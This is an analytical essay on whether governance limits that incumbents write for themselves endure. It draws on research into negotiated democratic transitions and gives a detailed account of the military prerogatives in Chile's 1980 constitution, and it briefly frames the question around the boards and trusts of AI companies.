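# Do governance reforms led by those in power last? Evidence from democratic transitions and AI developers

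## What it means for a reform to constrain the people who made it

Incumbents, the people who already control a state or an organisation, sometimes reform it themselves and accept limits on their own power. Outgoing authoritarian governments in Spain, South Korea and Chile helped set the terms on which elected governments replaced them between the late 1970s and 1990. A handover on terms that the old rulers set or agreed to is called a negotiated transition. More recently, the founders of AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have set up boards, trusts and written safety rules that affect what their firms may do. The reformers usually kept something for themselves, such as a protected budget or a majority of the votes. Political scientists have studied the state cases for about forty years, and most of the vocabulary for asking which limits hold comes from that research.

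A reform has difficulty constraining the people who made it because whoever has the power to make a rule can usually repeal it or write an exception. In *Leviathan*, Thomas Hobbes (1651) concluded that a sovereign is never subject to the civil laws, because he can repeal any law that troubles him and is therefore free of it even before he does. Hobbes held that nobody can be bound by a promise to himself, since "he that can bind, can release."

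The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constitutionalism* compares two imaginary monarchs. Rex has unlimited power. Regina has the same powers, except that she may not make laws about religion. This restriction hardly limits her if she may drop it whenever she likes, but it begins to look like a real limit if she first needs the votes of two thirds of her subjects. The two-thirds rule is an amendment lock, a rule that makes other rules hard to change, and most written constitutions contain one.

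Even if Regina cannot repeal a limit on her power, she can avoid it through interpretation, because she is also the judge. For example, she can order all shops to close on Sundays and declare that the decree concerns rest, not religion. The rule may still require something other than what she says it does, even when nobody can overrule her. The English bishop Benjamin Hoadly therefore went a little too far when he told the king in a 1717 sermon that whoever has the final say in interpreting the laws is the real lawgiver. New Zealand's courts cannot strike down a statute for exceeding constitutional limits, yet parliaments on the British model mostly keep within those limits. But anyone relying on such a limit depends on Regina's good behaviour.

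A reform may bind people other than those who made it. The political theorist Jon Elster once treated constitutions as a way for people to tie their own hands, as Ulysses did at the mast. By *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he had moved towards the historian Jens Arup Seip's view that people in politics try to bind others and never themselves. Elster thought this too stark but nearer the truth than his old position. He noted that Ulysses also constrained his rowers by putting wax in their ears. When a general gives up the presidency but guarantees the army's budget, only the first is self-restraint, because the guarantee binds his successors.

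### Two transitions and four obstacles

*Democratic Consolidation in Post-Transitional Settings* (Valenzuela, 1990) explains how such packages affect a new democracy. Following the political scientist Guillermo O'Donnell, Valenzuela divides the move from dictatorship to democracy into two transitions. The first leads to an elected government. The second, which may take decades, leads to a working democracy, where the people who win elections really govern. Parties and courts that revive during the handover help with both transitions.

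Rulers who can hold on to power for longer can set conditions for leaving, and they want guarantees that an election will not threaten their interests or liberty. These guarantees can include unelected legislative seats or an army outside the government's control. They reassure the old rulers because they take decisions away from whoever wins the vote. To make those decisions itself, an elected government has to undo part of the bargain that brought it into office. *Chile Recovers Its Democratic Past* (Scully and Ferreiro, 1992) quotes Francisco Franco's phrase for a dictator's aim in such a bargain, which is to leave the regime's main features "tied down, and well secured".

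Valenzuela deliberately set a low bar for a working democracy. Old democracies have uninformed voters and hidden campaign money, yet nobody doubts that they are democracies. So he listed four obstacles that must be absent, rather than virtues that a democracy must have.

Tutelary power, the broadest kind, is an unelected body's ill-defined power to oversee or override an elected government. A tutelary body can object to almost anything, whereas courts and audit offices check governments for specific purposes, such as ensuring compliance with the constitution or guarding against corruption. Portugal's military-dominated Council of the Revolution had a formal place in the constitution. Elsewhere the basis may be a vague clause naming the armed forces as guarantors of the constitution, or just the officers' belief that they are the permanent part of the state while governments come and go. Tutelary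 power does harm beyond the officers' own demands, because parties that agree with them can threaten rivals with military intervention instead of bargaining in parliament.

A reserved domain is an area of policy or resources that outgoing rulers keep out of elected officials' control. Military budgets and officers' promotions are typical examples, and Chile's military government left many others.

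Healthy democracies also put some areas of policy beyond politicians' reach, as the United States does with the Federal Reserve, its central bank. Valenzuela distinguishes this from a reserved domain by how the arrangement arose and what keeps it in place. In a democracy, political actors who represent some part of the public negotiate the insulation and agree to it. A reserved domain is created by people who answer to no voters but have enough control over the state to credibly threaten destabilisation. Elected officials would like to control the area, but they hold off because they fear a return to authoritarian rule.

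The legal text can be the same in both cases. Chile's outgoing regime created an autonomous central bank and named its first board, including some members sympathetic to the opposition, so one cannot tell from the statute alone which sort of arrangement it is. One also has to know what politicians want and fear. Valenzuela admitted that this is hard to judge in the case of armies. When a government shows no interest in controlling its officers, an observer cannot easily tell whether it believes in leaving them alone or lacks the power to control them. An army that politicians are happy to leave alone is not a reserved domain by his definition, but he still thought it dangerous, because officers with weapons and an independent organisation tend sooner or later to question the government's policies.

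Biased electoral rules are harder to identify, because every voting system favours somebody. Valenzuela counted them as an obstacle when the people in power during a transition wrote them so that a significant body of opinion would get far fewer seats than its votes warranted. He did not count Britain's rules, which regularly turn a minority of votes into a majority of seats, because they are as old as its democracy and nobody devised them to handicap a particular set of opponents.

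The last obstacle is the threat of force as an alternative to elections. *Classifying Political Regimes* (Alvarez, Cheibub and colleagues, 1996) describes an unusually open example, a 1929 decree in El Salvador that set out who could vote and when the polls would open, then stationed soldiers at the polling places "in case the Opposition wins". Most threats are less explicit. If powerful people still regard a coup as one way to change the government, elected politicians make concessions to avoid one, and each concession gives those people a reason to maintain the threat. Valenzuela believed that without this threat the other three obstacles could not survive in the long run. He may have overstated this, because a minority with enough seats to block a constitutional amendment can protect a reserved domain by voting, as long as everyone follows the rules. That possibility matters a good deal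 for companies because they have no armies.

### Civilian control of the military

An army has really given up its privileges when elected civilians control it, meaning that they can decide military budgets, missions and appointments and make officers obey those decisions. *Institutionalising Civilian Control of the Military in New Democracies* (Kuehn, 2016) divides this control into authority and oversight. Civilians have authority if they can decide any political matter and take back decisions they have delegated to the military. They have oversight if they can see how officers carry out their orders and can punish disobedience. Civilian control also requires institutions such as a defence ministry under civilian command and a legislature that scrutinises the budget, and the military's own exemptions must be removed.

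Many researchers have used a simpler measure and counted coups. Croissant, Kuehn and colleagues (2010), in *Beyond the Fallacy of Coup-ism*, objected that officers have many other ways to restrict what an elected leader can decide and carry out. An army that already gets what it wants does not need a coup. Kohn (1997) sets different standards for new and mature democracies. A new democracy must ensure that its army neither attempts a coup nor defies civilian authority. In a mature one, civilians must prevail in military policy, even against officers who have great prestige and doubt the civilian leadership.

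### Four tests of a limit

Four questions follow for any limit that incumbents have written, in a state or in a company.

1. Has it stopped leaders from doing something they wanted to do? A ban on something nobody had in mind costs nothing to accept.
2. Can they change it alone? This is Regina's case, and it covers convenient reinterpretation as well as repeal.
3. Has anyone used the power to enforce it? A veto that nobody has ever cast may be formidable, or it may be a dead letter.
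4. Has it survived a change of leader? Some limits last only as long as one person's temper or interests happen to suit them.

A durable constraint is a limit that stops leaders from doing something they want to do, that they cannot lift alone, and that survives a change of leader. Past enforcement is not part of that definition, but it is some of the best evidence that a limit meets it. A durable limit is not necessarily a good one. A guaranteed army budget can meet the full definition while frustrating several elected presidents in a row, so it also matters whom a limit binds.

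### Why the absence of conflict proves little

A long quiet period is weak evidence that a limit works, because civilians may be avoiding a fight with the army. In Kuehn's account of how civilians and officers bargain, civilians weigh the value of controlling some area against the likely harm from a fight over it. If the army looks too strong, they leave its privilege alone, and there is no conflict to observe. They are also partly guessing, because democratic politics happens in the open and military decisions do not, so officers can judge the civilians' strength better than civilians can judge theirs. Kuehn expects elected governments to begin with the privileges that matter most to them and least to the military, so early victories are poor evidence about the privileges that officers would fight to keep.

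Valenzuela made the same point about whole countries, arguing that elected governments can follow one another for years merely because their leaders avoid provoking anyone powerful. He therefore looked at how confrontations were resolved rather than how long elected government had lasted. The outcome of a dispute over wages or the prosecution of officers also shows people who gets to decide, and they adjust their expectations accordingly.

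Cheibub, Gandhi and Vreeland (2010), in *Democracy and dictatorship revisited*, point out that researchers who sort countries into democracies and dictatorships cannot tell whether a popular ruling party would step down after a defeat until it loses. Malaysia's ruling party fell short of a majority in 1969, and the government declared an emergency, closed parliament and rewrote the constitution. Japan's Liberal Democrats, in office since 1955, lost in 1993 and let the opposition take over. Cheibub and colleagues assume that each party would have behaved the same way if it had lost earlier, so they class Malaysia as a dictatorship and Japan as a democracy.

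Botswana's ruling party had won all eight elections since independence in 1966, apparently fairly, but nobody could say what it would do if it lost. Cheibub and colleagues coded the country as a dictatorship out of caution and marked the entry as a possible error. In all, they coded 11.9 per cent of the country-years in their data as dictatorship only because no ruling party had yet lost an election and left office. Alvarez and colleagues had earlier quoted a specialist writing in 1988 who would not have been surprised if Botswana's rulers abandoned elections rather than lose one.

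The Botswana Democratic Party lost the 2024 election after 58 years in power. Motseta (2024), in *Seismic change in Botswana*, reported that President Mokgweetsi Masisi conceded before the final results were out. His concession shows that the party would accept defeat in 2024, but it is weaker evidence that it would have done so in 1988. Cheibub and colleagues give credit for a peaceful defeat only to governments that won office under the same electoral rules. Mexico's long-ruling party lost the presidency in 2000 under rules that had changed in 1996, so they date Mexican democracy from 2000 rather than earlier. Before 2024, outsiders could not be sure that Botswana's ruling party would accept defeat. They are about as uncertain whether a company board that has never overruled its chief executive would do so.

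### The vocabulary of company governance

In a company, the power to set and enforce limits depends mostly on who can vote and who can sue. Shareholders ordinarily elect the board of directors, which has legal authority over the business and hires and fires the chief executive. Shares carry voting rights, used to elect directors and approve major changes, and economic rights to dividends and part of the price if someone buys the company. Some classes of share have many votes and others none, so a founder with a small claim on the profits may still pick the directors. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must by law weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Directors have wide discretion in how they do this, and few people can challenge their decisions. In Delaware, whose law governs most large American companies, only shareholders can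 sue over this duty, and they must together hold at least 2 per cent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. Employees, customers and the general public cannot sue, even where the stated purpose is their welfare. A nonprofit has no shareholders, and the power to take its board to court for neglecting its mission usually belongs to the state's attorney general.

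## Why leaders agree to limits on their own power

Shareholders can sometimes sue directors who they think have broken the rules, but a general who gives up the presidency in return for a promise cannot sue if it is broken, because the people who made it now run the state. If he expects them to break it, he may refuse a deal that would have left both sides better off. This is a commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because one side will gain by breaking its promise once it holds power.

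### The commitment problem

In the best-known version, by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, rich rulers face a threat of revolution and would like to buy off the crowds by offering to share more of the country's wealth. But everyone knows that the offer will lapse when the crowds go home. The rich therefore extend the vote, so that the poor can tax them later even if the rich object.

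Fearon and Francois (2026) think that the opposition's promises are the greater obstacle. Once in government, opposition leaders can tax, sack or prosecute the people who let them take power. Their paper, *A Theory of Elite-Initiated Democratization, Illustrated With the Case of Myanmar*, quotes the political scientist Barbara Geddes, who wrote in 1999 that for departing dictators, "much of their bargaining power disappears the minute they leave office".

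This example uses invented numbers to show how a deal can fail. Suppose that ruling a country is worth 100 a year and that the regime spends 40 on repression, which leaves it with 60. A democracy would not need to spend the 40. The opposition offers to pay the old rulers 70 a year if they step down and would keep the remaining 30, so both sides would gain.

The rulers then have to consider what the opposition will do once it is in office. If it breaks its promise, the rulers could attempt a coup. Say that a coup has a 60 per cent chance of restoring the dictatorship, which is worth 60 to them, and that they lose 6 by attempting it. A coup is then worth 0.6 × 60 − 6 = 30. A government that gives them 30 can therefore prevent a coup, so it has no reason to give them the promised 70. The rulers stay in power because they expect only 30 if they leave and already have 60.

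Threatening a coup does not solve the problem, because the value of a coup determines the figure of 30. In an earlier model by Sutter (1995), a government either keeps its promise or breaks it completely, so an army can credibly threaten to step in. Fearon and Francois object that governments can break promises gradually, by trimming a budget or creating a new post, and stop just short of the point where officers would rather fight.

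Their formal model reaches the same result with fewer assumptions. In the model, dictatorship is costly because it risks revolution, but a coup itself costs nothing, so the 6 in the example is not part of the model. Let S be the chance that the regime survives each year, and δ the weight it gives to next year's income compared with this year's. If ruling brings in 1 a year, staying in power is worth V = S/(1 − δS). Leaving office multiplies the army's chance of holding power by a fraction p, so a coup is worth pV, and an elected government never has to pay the army more than that to prevent one. If p is below 1, even at 0.99, pV is less than V, so the army never hands over full control.

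This result is probably too stark for real governments because it assumes that elected politicians know exactly how little the officers will accept. In Kuehn's account, the politicians are partly guessing, so a sensible one would leave a margin for error.

### Why a veto on paper is not enough

Outgoing rulers can try to protect themselves by writing a constitution that favors them and gives them a veto over amendments. Michael Albertus and Victor Menaldo find that the outgoing regime had written the constitution in about half of the democratic transitions since 1945. Fearon and Francois doubt that a constitution alone is enough to protect the old rulers. A new government with a large majority can declare it illegitimate because dictators imposed it, then offer military officers just enough to prevent a coup. In Myanmar, the army's constitution barred the leader of the party that won the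 2015 election from becoming president. The party created a post above the presidency for her, and the generals didn't stop it.

The old rulers need direct control of something valuable that a government cannot take by passing a law, such as a ministry they staff, a mining region their troops occupy or a group of companies their families run. They already receive the income from it, so they do not have to threaten anyone to get it, and a government that wants it has to start the conflict.

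Suppose the old rulers in the example keep direct control of 65 and leave 35 to the elected government. They are 5 better off than under dictatorship. The government would like all 100, but it has only a 40 per cent chance of winning a confrontation. If it also loses 6 by fighting, whether or not it wins, a fight would leave it with 0.4 × 100 − 6 = 34 on average. That is less than the 35 it already has, so it leaves the old rulers' share alone.

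| Arrangement | Old rulers get | Opposition gets | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictatorship continues | 60 | 0 | Repression uses up the other 40 |
| Opposition promises 70 | 70 | 30 | Both gain, but the opposition will not keep its word |
| Opposition pays the value of a coup | 30 | 70 | The rulers foresee this and refuse to leave |
| Rulers keep direct control of 65 | 65 | 35 | Neither side gains by fighting |

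The rulers need to keep at least 60 to make leaving worthwhile, but if they keep more than 66, the government would rather fight. So direct control of the 70 that the opposition originally promised would not last.

The deal also depends on the army remaining strong. If its chance of winning falls to 50 per cent, a fight becomes worth 44 to the government, and the officers must give up 9 of their 65 to keep the peace. They would still prefer this to a coup, which is now worth only 24 to them. Fearon and Francois (2020) analysed this gradual decline in an earlier version of the model, *A Theory of Elite-Initiated Democratization*, in which the officers hand over more as they weaken. Reserved powers can therefore fade without a confrontation, and officers may agree to a deal knowing that this will happen.

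Leaders will not agree to give up power if they expect to lose everything soon afterwards. In the example, they gain only 5 a year by leaving, which would hardly make up for that loss if it came within a few years. Fearon and Francois infer that organised armies and ruling parties should be more willing to try such a deal than personal dictators, who keep less of their coercive power after leaving office.

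Officers are more likely to attempt a coup if they suddenly learn that they will lose power than if their power declines slowly. If they learn that by next year they will be too weak to attempt one, they can expect to receive nothing from then on, so a coup worth 30 today looks better than waiting. Fearon and Francois think Myanmar's generals received this kind of signal when their opponents won a second landslide in 2020, a few months before the army took back power.

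Foreign aid can make a deal easier, but only if the old rulers control part of the money. Suppose donors add 20 a year once there is an elected government, bringing the total to 120. If that government has to pay the old rulers only what a coup would be worth to them, it keeps all 20 and they still refuse to leave. If the old rulers directly control 65 per cent of the total, they get 78.

The logic is persuasive, but the evidence comes mainly from Myanmar. Fearon and Francois built the model to explain Myanmar, so Myanmar cannot also serve as an independent test of it. They may also underestimate written rules. In 2020 they described a constitution as an attempt to remove ambiguity, so that both sides know what would count as breaking the deal. Such a document can help many people recognise a breach at the same time and act together, even though it cannot punish anyone.

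### Limits that cost too much to break

England after 1688 is the usual example of a government that kept its promises because it had more to lose by breaking them. North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, begin with the problem of lending money to a king. He may repay to protect his reputation, since he will want to borrow again. But a king who might lose a war, and his throne with it, cares much less about his credit in ten years' time, so this incentive is weakest when he most needs the money. It also weakens when he finds another lender. Once Italian merchants were operating on a larger scale, Edward I confiscated the wealth of the Jews, who had been lending to him.

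The Stuart kings, who ruled England from 1603, obtained most of their loans under threat and repaid them unpredictably. The Crown borrowed £111,891 in 1604–5, nominally for one year, and still owed more than £20,000 of it at the end of 1609.

William of Orange took the throne from James II in 1688, and from then on the Crown needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of its agreements. Parliament represented wealthy people, who had good reason to refuse a default. North and Weingast argue that a constitution has to be self-enforcing in this way, meaning that each party is better off keeping it than breaking it. Government borrowing rose more than tenfold between 1688 and 1697, partly because England was at war with France for most of that time and the government wanted more money. But earlier Stuart kings had badly wanted money too, and they had to force people to lend it.

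Critics replied that the Bill of Rights of 1689 mostly repeated old rights and that interest rates showed no sharp break after the Revolution. Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, accepted much of this but pointed to a change in how long the king's revenue grants lasted. James II had received most of his revenue for life. Parliament gave William the customs duties for six months, then for another six, then for a year, and only later for four and five years at a time.

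Cox estimated what share of the Crown's income Parliament could threaten to cut off, giving less weight to taxes that would lapse later. The share rose from about 7 per cent under James to 69 per cent under William and his co-ruler, Mary. If the king broke his word, Parliament could decline to renew his taxes, without having to sue him or raise an army.

The king benefited too. Parliament was more willing to vote taxes that it could soon withdraw, and by 1695 tax receipts were more than double their average in the twenty years before James came to the throne. New statutes also helped by making it illegal to keep a standing army in peacetime without Parliament's consent. A king who planned to crush Parliament by force would have to break the law early and visibly, giving his opponents time to organise.

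England's Parliament, like Myanmar's officers, held something that the other side needed and could not easily seize. But England is weaker evidence about why incumbents agree to limits, because the people who wrote the limits there had just removed the incumbent.

### Conceding from strength

Some authoritarian rulers allow free elections with few protections for themselves if they lose. In a 2012 essay, the political scientists Slater and Wong suggested that these rulers do not expect to lose. A military government leaves office when it allows democracy, but a ruling party can stay in power by winning a fair election.

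Slater and Wong argue that a ruling party is most likely to concede democratic reforms in a "bittersweet spot", when it is still strong enough to expect to win free elections but has had a clear warning that its power has peaked. The warning may be a disappointing election, an economic crisis, mass protests or a foreign patron's threat to withdraw support. Even then, a leader still has to decide to take the risk. A party that waits much longer may lose the first free election and then face revenge.

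The ruling parties in Taiwan and South Korea could both take credit for decades of fast economic growth. Both began to lose electoral support in the early 1980s, despite repression and electoral districts heavily skewed in their favor. Taiwan's president, Chiang Ching-kuo, started to open up the political system while his party, the Kuomintang, was still dominant. The party held the presidency until 2000.

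South Korea's military-backed government resisted demands for democracy for most of the 1980s, then conceded in 1987 under pressure from mass demonstrations and with its own officers divided. Its candidate, the retired general Roh Tae-woo, won that year's presidential election with just over a third of the vote because two opposition leaders ran against each other. His victory fits Slater and Wong's theory better than the government's concession under pressure does, and Taiwan is a more convincing example of a confident concession.

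They later wrote *Authoritarian-Led Democratization* (2020) with Rachel Beatty Riedl and Daniel Ziblatt, which extends the argument to other regions and periods and makes the strength of the ruling party its central condition. *Authoritarian Institutions and Regime Survival*, a statistical study of 108 countries between 1946 and 2002, links authoritarian parties to a higher chance of democratisation. It explains the link by the protection that parties give old elites after the transition.

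But a strong party can also decide to change nothing. Slater and Wong thought in 2012 that Singapore's ruling party was ideally placed to concede, but it went on winning under the existing system. When a party concedes and keeps winning, as the Kuomintang did until 2000, outsiders cannot be sure that it would accept defeat. The same doubt applied to Botswana's ruling party before 2024.

Armies cannot stand for election, but they may have a party they trust to protect their interests. Self (2022), in *Bounded Democratization*, argues that having such a party affects how tightly departing officers restrict elected politicians. Officers want a party that shares their interests, will survive the transition and can win enough power to be useful. Without one, they build more protections into the political system themselves, for example by banning candidates or appointing senators.

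Self tested this with 525 regime transitions from four datasets. Self used nineteen yes-or-no questions, such as whether officers designed the legislature or barred an important party, to score how far the military had restricted the new system on a scale from 0 to 1. Thailand in 2007 scored highest, because the army created an appointed senate and banned leading politicians from the previous government. South Korea in 1987 was less restricted. Civilians drafted its constitution, voters approved it, and the officers had a friendly party to rely on.

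The pattern is fairly modest. One dataset, which uses a strict definition of military rule, contains 52 transitions to more competitive systems. Where parties were weaker than the median, 15 of 26 armies imposed above-median restrictions, compared with 11 of 26 where parties were stronger. After Self adjusted for other differences between countries, party strength had a statistically significant link with looser restrictions. Better party organisation was also linked with looser restrictions, but that link could have been due to chance. Self had no direct measure of trust and had to assume that armies trusted the parties they had governed alongside. Distrust is a plausible explanation for the tighter restrictions, and it fits Myanmar and Thailand, but these figures do not establish it.

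### Did the rulers mean to give up power?

All these accounts assume that rulers have a reasonable idea of what they are doing. In *Democracy by mistake*, Treisman (2020) examined democratisation since 1800 to see how often this was true. He used eight definitions of democratisation, some requiring a large move towards democracy and others the crossing of a threshold. These identified 316 episodes, but he dropped 46 because he could find no actual democratic reform. He wrote summaries of the remaining 270, using more than 2,000 sources, including histories, newspapers, diaries and memoirs.

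Treisman then rated how well each episode fitted five theories in which rulers deliberately democratise to head off a revolution, persuade citizens to fight in a war, win votes against a rival faction, reduce patronage or settle a long deadlock between social groups. He also looked for ten kinds of mistake by rulers, such as calling an avoidable election or needlessly alienating the army. He rated his confidence in each judgement on a five-point scale and counted those he considered at least probable.

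At least one of the five theories fitted between 22 and 39 per cent of episodes, depending on the definition, with an average of 29 per cent. At least one mistake contributed to between 67 and 85 per cent, with an average of 74 per cent. For example, Argentina's General Leopoldo Galtieri invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982 because he was sure Britain would not fight. Mikhail Gorbachev offered reforms that he hoped would strengthen Soviet socialism. Franco believed he had left his regime secure, but the prime minister of his chosen successor, King Juan Carlos, dismantled the dictatorship.

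A research assistant coded 14 randomly chosen episodes from the same sources and agreed with Treisman on all 12 that he had attributed to mistakes. This suggests the coding is consistent, although both coders knew how each episode had ended.

The bigger difficulty is that Treisman defines "mistake" broadly. He counts a decision as a mistake if a better option was available, even when the ruler reasoned perfectly from bad information. One important mistake anywhere in the chain of events is enough for him to classify the whole episode as a mistake. Many dictators who died in office presumably made important mistakes by this definition too, but he studied only cases that ended in democratisation, so he makes no general causal claim.

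Mistakes and deliberate choices also overlap. On average, 23 per cent of episodes were deliberate and free of important mistakes. In another 19 per cent, one of the five theories fitted even though the ruler had first made a mistake. In total, rulers made some kind of deliberate choice in about two fifths of cases. Treisman does not count it as a mistake when rulers democratise because they expect to win, and his five theories do not include that motive. So the finding that deliberate choice explains at most about a third of cases applies to those five theories and leaves Slater and Wong's theory largely untested.

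The two sides disagree about particular leaders, including B. J. Habibie, who became Indonesia's president in 1998. Slater and Wong present him as conceding democracy so that his party could thrive under it. Treisman puts him among the leaders who undermined the regimes that had promoted them, along with Taiwan's Lee Teng-hui, whom furious party veterans expelled after his presidency. Both descriptions could be right, because a reform can benefit the leader, and even the party in the long run, while horrifying the colleagues who put that leader in charge.

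Those who stress elite design can fairly reply that Treisman is explaining a different decision. He explains how rulers came to lose power, while they ask what rulers protect once they are leaving it. Self's argument, for instance, applies only after officers have accepted competitive elections. In Chile, Augusto Pinochet called a referendum that he was certain he would win, lost it, and then negotiated protections for the army. He had to negotiate because of his mistake, but he negotiated deliberately. The later loss of those protections does not prove that a ruler bargained badly, because in Fearon and Francois's model both sides know from the start that the army's share may disappear.

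But careful designers make mistakes too. Turkey's General Kenan Evren oversaw a return to elections in 1983 under a constitution his own regime had written. He later regretted not also creating a party friendly to the army, and compared the result to walking a sheep to market and then "presenting the meat to somebody else".

A reformer's motives are a poor guide to whether a limit will last. They are hard to establish, since leaders write memoirs to justify themselves and can easily claim that a failed plan was meant to promote democracy. Motives also change. A king may sincerely intend to repay a loan until he starts losing a war, and a general who only wanted to buy time may find ten years later that he would lose too much by staging a coup.

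Knowing why leaders accepted a limit helps predict when it will face its first serious test. If a party conceded because it expected to win, the test will come when it loses. A leader who misjudged what he was giving away will probably try to get it back as soon as he notices, so the first few years matter most. Military officers who kept a source of income may keep to the agreement for decades, until an elected government tries to take that income away or they realize they will soon be too weak to defend it.

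## Chile: powers the military kept and how they were removed

General Augusto Pinochet led Chile's military government from 1973 to 1990. In 1980 the government adopted a constitution it had designed. That text is still in force, so it is an inherited constitution, meaning one written under a dictatorship and kept after elections begin. It first constrained Pinochet himself, by requiring a referendum in 1988 on giving him eight more years as president. The junta, the council of service chiefs that made the laws, planned to hold the vote without an independent electoral court. *The Constitution-Building Process in Chile* (Montes and Vial 2005) recounts how the Constitutional Tribunal, whose judges all owed their seats to the regime, ruled that the court had to be operating in time for the vote. Pinochet lost by 55 per cent to 43 and kept to the timetable for elections.

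### What the armed forces kept

The constitution let Pinochet remain commander of the army for eight years after the handover. Patricio Aylwin, who won the presidency in December 1989, asked him to resign for the good of the country. Pinochet refused and gave the same reason, according to Scully and Ferreiro.

Other commanders had fixed terms, and the president needed a majority on the National Security Council to dismiss one. The heads of the army, navy, air force and national police held four of its eight seats, so at least one of them had to vote against a colleague. In 1994, Aylwin's successor, Eduardo Frei, asked the police chief, Rodolfo Stange, to retire after a court convicted seventeen policemen in a murder case. Stange refused, and Frei could not dismiss him without the council's approval. Stange stayed until 1995.

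The council also had a tutelary power to object formally to anything it thought endangered the institutional order. According to Montes and Vial, the original text's verb for "object" meant, in Chilean administrative law, to deny an act legal effect. The council also chose four senators and two of the Constitutional Tribunal's seven judges.

Two rules protected the military's funding. A 1958 law gave the armed forces 10 per cent of the income of Codelco, the state copper company, outside the ordinary budget. The junta added a guaranteed minimum, and the treasury had to cover any shortfall in copper income. The second rule kept the ordinary military budget from falling below its 1989 level, adjusted for inflation. Commanders also decided which officers to put forward for promotion or retirement.

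A 1978 decree granted amnesty for crimes committed in the regime's first five years, when most of the killings took place. The Supreme Court upheld the decree and would not allow the crimes to be investigated. Pinochet had chosen twelve of the court's seventeen judges, including six in his last months in power, after offering older judges the equivalent of $44,400 to retire.

High voting thresholds in Congress protected these privileges. By the time Aylwin took office, most changes to the constitution needed a three-fifths majority in both houses, and changes to some chapters, including the one on the armed forces, needed two thirds. "Organic" laws, which covered matters such as military careers and budgets, needed four sevenths.

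### How a third of the vote became a Senate majority

Aylwin's centre-left coalition, the Concertación, won 56.3 per cent of the Senate vote in 1989 and 22 of the 38 elected seats. The main right-wing list won the other 16 seats, or 42 per cent, with 33.28 per cent of the vote by Valenzuela's count. Scully and Ferreiro give the right 35.4 per cent of the vote, but Valenzuela's figure leaves out the smaller right-wing lists.

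Each constituency elected two senators, and each list could run two candidates. The leading list took both seats only if its candidates' combined vote was more than twice that of the second-placed list. Otherwise the top two lists took one seat each. With only two lists, a result of 65 to 35 would therefore split the seats evenly, as 51 to 49 would, and a list with slightly more than a third of the vote everywhere would win half the seats.

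If the Concertación took both seats in three of the nineteen constituencies and the two sides split the other sixteen, the total would be 22 seats to 16. In western Santiago, the future president Ricardo Lagos won about 31 per cent of the vote but lost to Jaime Guzmán, a principal author of the constitution, who won about 17 per cent. Lagos's running mate came first, but their combined vote was less than double that of Guzmán's list, so they won only one of the two seats.

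The Concertación kept its majority despite this apparent unfairness, winning 58 per cent of the elected seats with 56 per cent of the vote. The right's bonus seats came from smaller lists. Scully and Ferreiro thought the system's designers had probably hoped for a much larger distortion.

The nine appointed senators gave the right a Senate majority, raising it from 16 elected seats to 25 of 47. The Security Council chose four retired commanders, the Supreme Court chose two former judges and a former comptroller general (the state's chief auditor), and the president chose a former university rector and a former minister. The outgoing regime filled all nine seats before it left. Scully and Ferreiro sometimes count only eight appointed senators, which still gives the right a majority, with 24 of 46.

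The table shows how many votes each kind of measure needed if every senator attended, and how far short the Concertación's 22 fell.

| Measure | Votes needed with 47 senators | Shortfall | Votes needed with only the 38 elected | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary law | 24 | 2 | 20 | 0 |
| Organic law (four sevenths) | 27 | 5 | 22 | 0 |
| Most amendments (three fifths) | 29 | 7 | 23 | 1 |
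| Protected chapters (two thirds) | 32 | 10 | 26 | 4 |

The coalition held 72 of the 120 seats in the lower house, exactly the three fifths needed to amend most of the constitution. In a fully elected Senate, it would have been one vote short. The appointed senators left it seven votes short. Even without them, the coalition would have needed opposition votes in both houses to amend the chapter on the armed forces.

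The right used its veto almost at once. In January 1991 an amendment to let voters choose mayors and local councils won three fifths of the lower house but only 23 votes in the Senate. Congress passed such a reform later that year, although Scully and Ferreiro had expected the right to keep blocking it for some time because Pinochet's supporters ran most town halls. Montes and Vial explain that without the reform the Concertación would have appointed more than 300 mayors itself.

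### Powers that officers seldom used

Valenzuela argued that Chile could not complete its second transition while these powers remained. Montes and Vial think scholars who took this view overstated it, because Chile had clean elections, stable coalitions and no real fear of a coup for a decade before the main reform.

Martínez Sarrasague (2008), in *Subordinación militar al poder civil y “enclaves autoritarios” en Chile*, adds that officers barely used the powers they had. The Security Council met fifteen times up to 2000. It never took a vote, and its military members never called a meeting. It played no part in Aylwin's two worst confrontations with the army, both over an inquiry into the army's purchase of a company owned by Pinochet's son. The army put pressure on him with troops rather than its constitutional powers. In December 1990 it mobilised troops across the country without telling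 the government, and in 1993 its generals met at headquarters in combat dress while units went on alert.

Civilians also used the junta's rules in ways it had not intended. Aylwin could not cut the military budget below its 1989 level, but he raised it only for inflation. As the economy grew, military spending fell from 2.70 per cent of national income in 1990 to 1.83 per cent in 1994. Only commanders could propose promotions, but the president had to sign them. Aylwin did not sign promotions for officers implicated in human rights abuses, and they had to retire when younger officers rose past them.

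These gains were real but modest. The armed forces received a smaller share of a growing economy but kept all of their 1989 purchasing power. Aylwin could block promotions, but he could choose generals only from those the commander proposed.

The Security Council's inactivity is also weaker evidence than it looks. The council could do nothing unless officers acted, but most of the military's other privileges, such as the annual copper money and the appointed senators' votes, required no action from them. Martínez Sarrasague concludes that those senators and the supermajority requirements protected the military better than anything the commanders controlled. At least four attempts to remove the main privileges failed in Congress under Aylwin and Frei. The council also had some value as a threat. When a judge charged Pinochet during Lagos's presidency, Lagos called a council meeting after hearing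 that the commanders would if he didn't.

Martínez Sarrasague argues that the Chilean military's privileges helped democracy by ruling out purges and deep budget cuts that might have provoked a revolt, though he admits that he cannot identify a specific clash the rules prevented. Argentina's generals got no such privileges, and its army staged four uprisings between 1987 and 1990. But Argentina's army was also divided and had recently lost a war, so the comparison is weak evidence for his argument.

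The delay is easier to establish than the benefit. Chilean presidents waited fifteen years for the right to dismiss a commander, and military finance took almost twice as long to reform. But the constitution was not the only cause of the delay. Martínez Sarrasague points out that dismissing Pinochet before 1997 could have set off a crisis even if the law had allowed it.

### The bargain of 1989

The first changes came before Aylwin took office. Under the constitution's original text, amendments to the most sensitive chapters needed the approval of two successive Congresses. But the drafters had forgotten to protect the chapter on amendments, so a future Congress could have used the ordinary three-fifths procedure to rewrite the amending rules and then changed everything else under the new ones. This gap was discovered during the negotiations.

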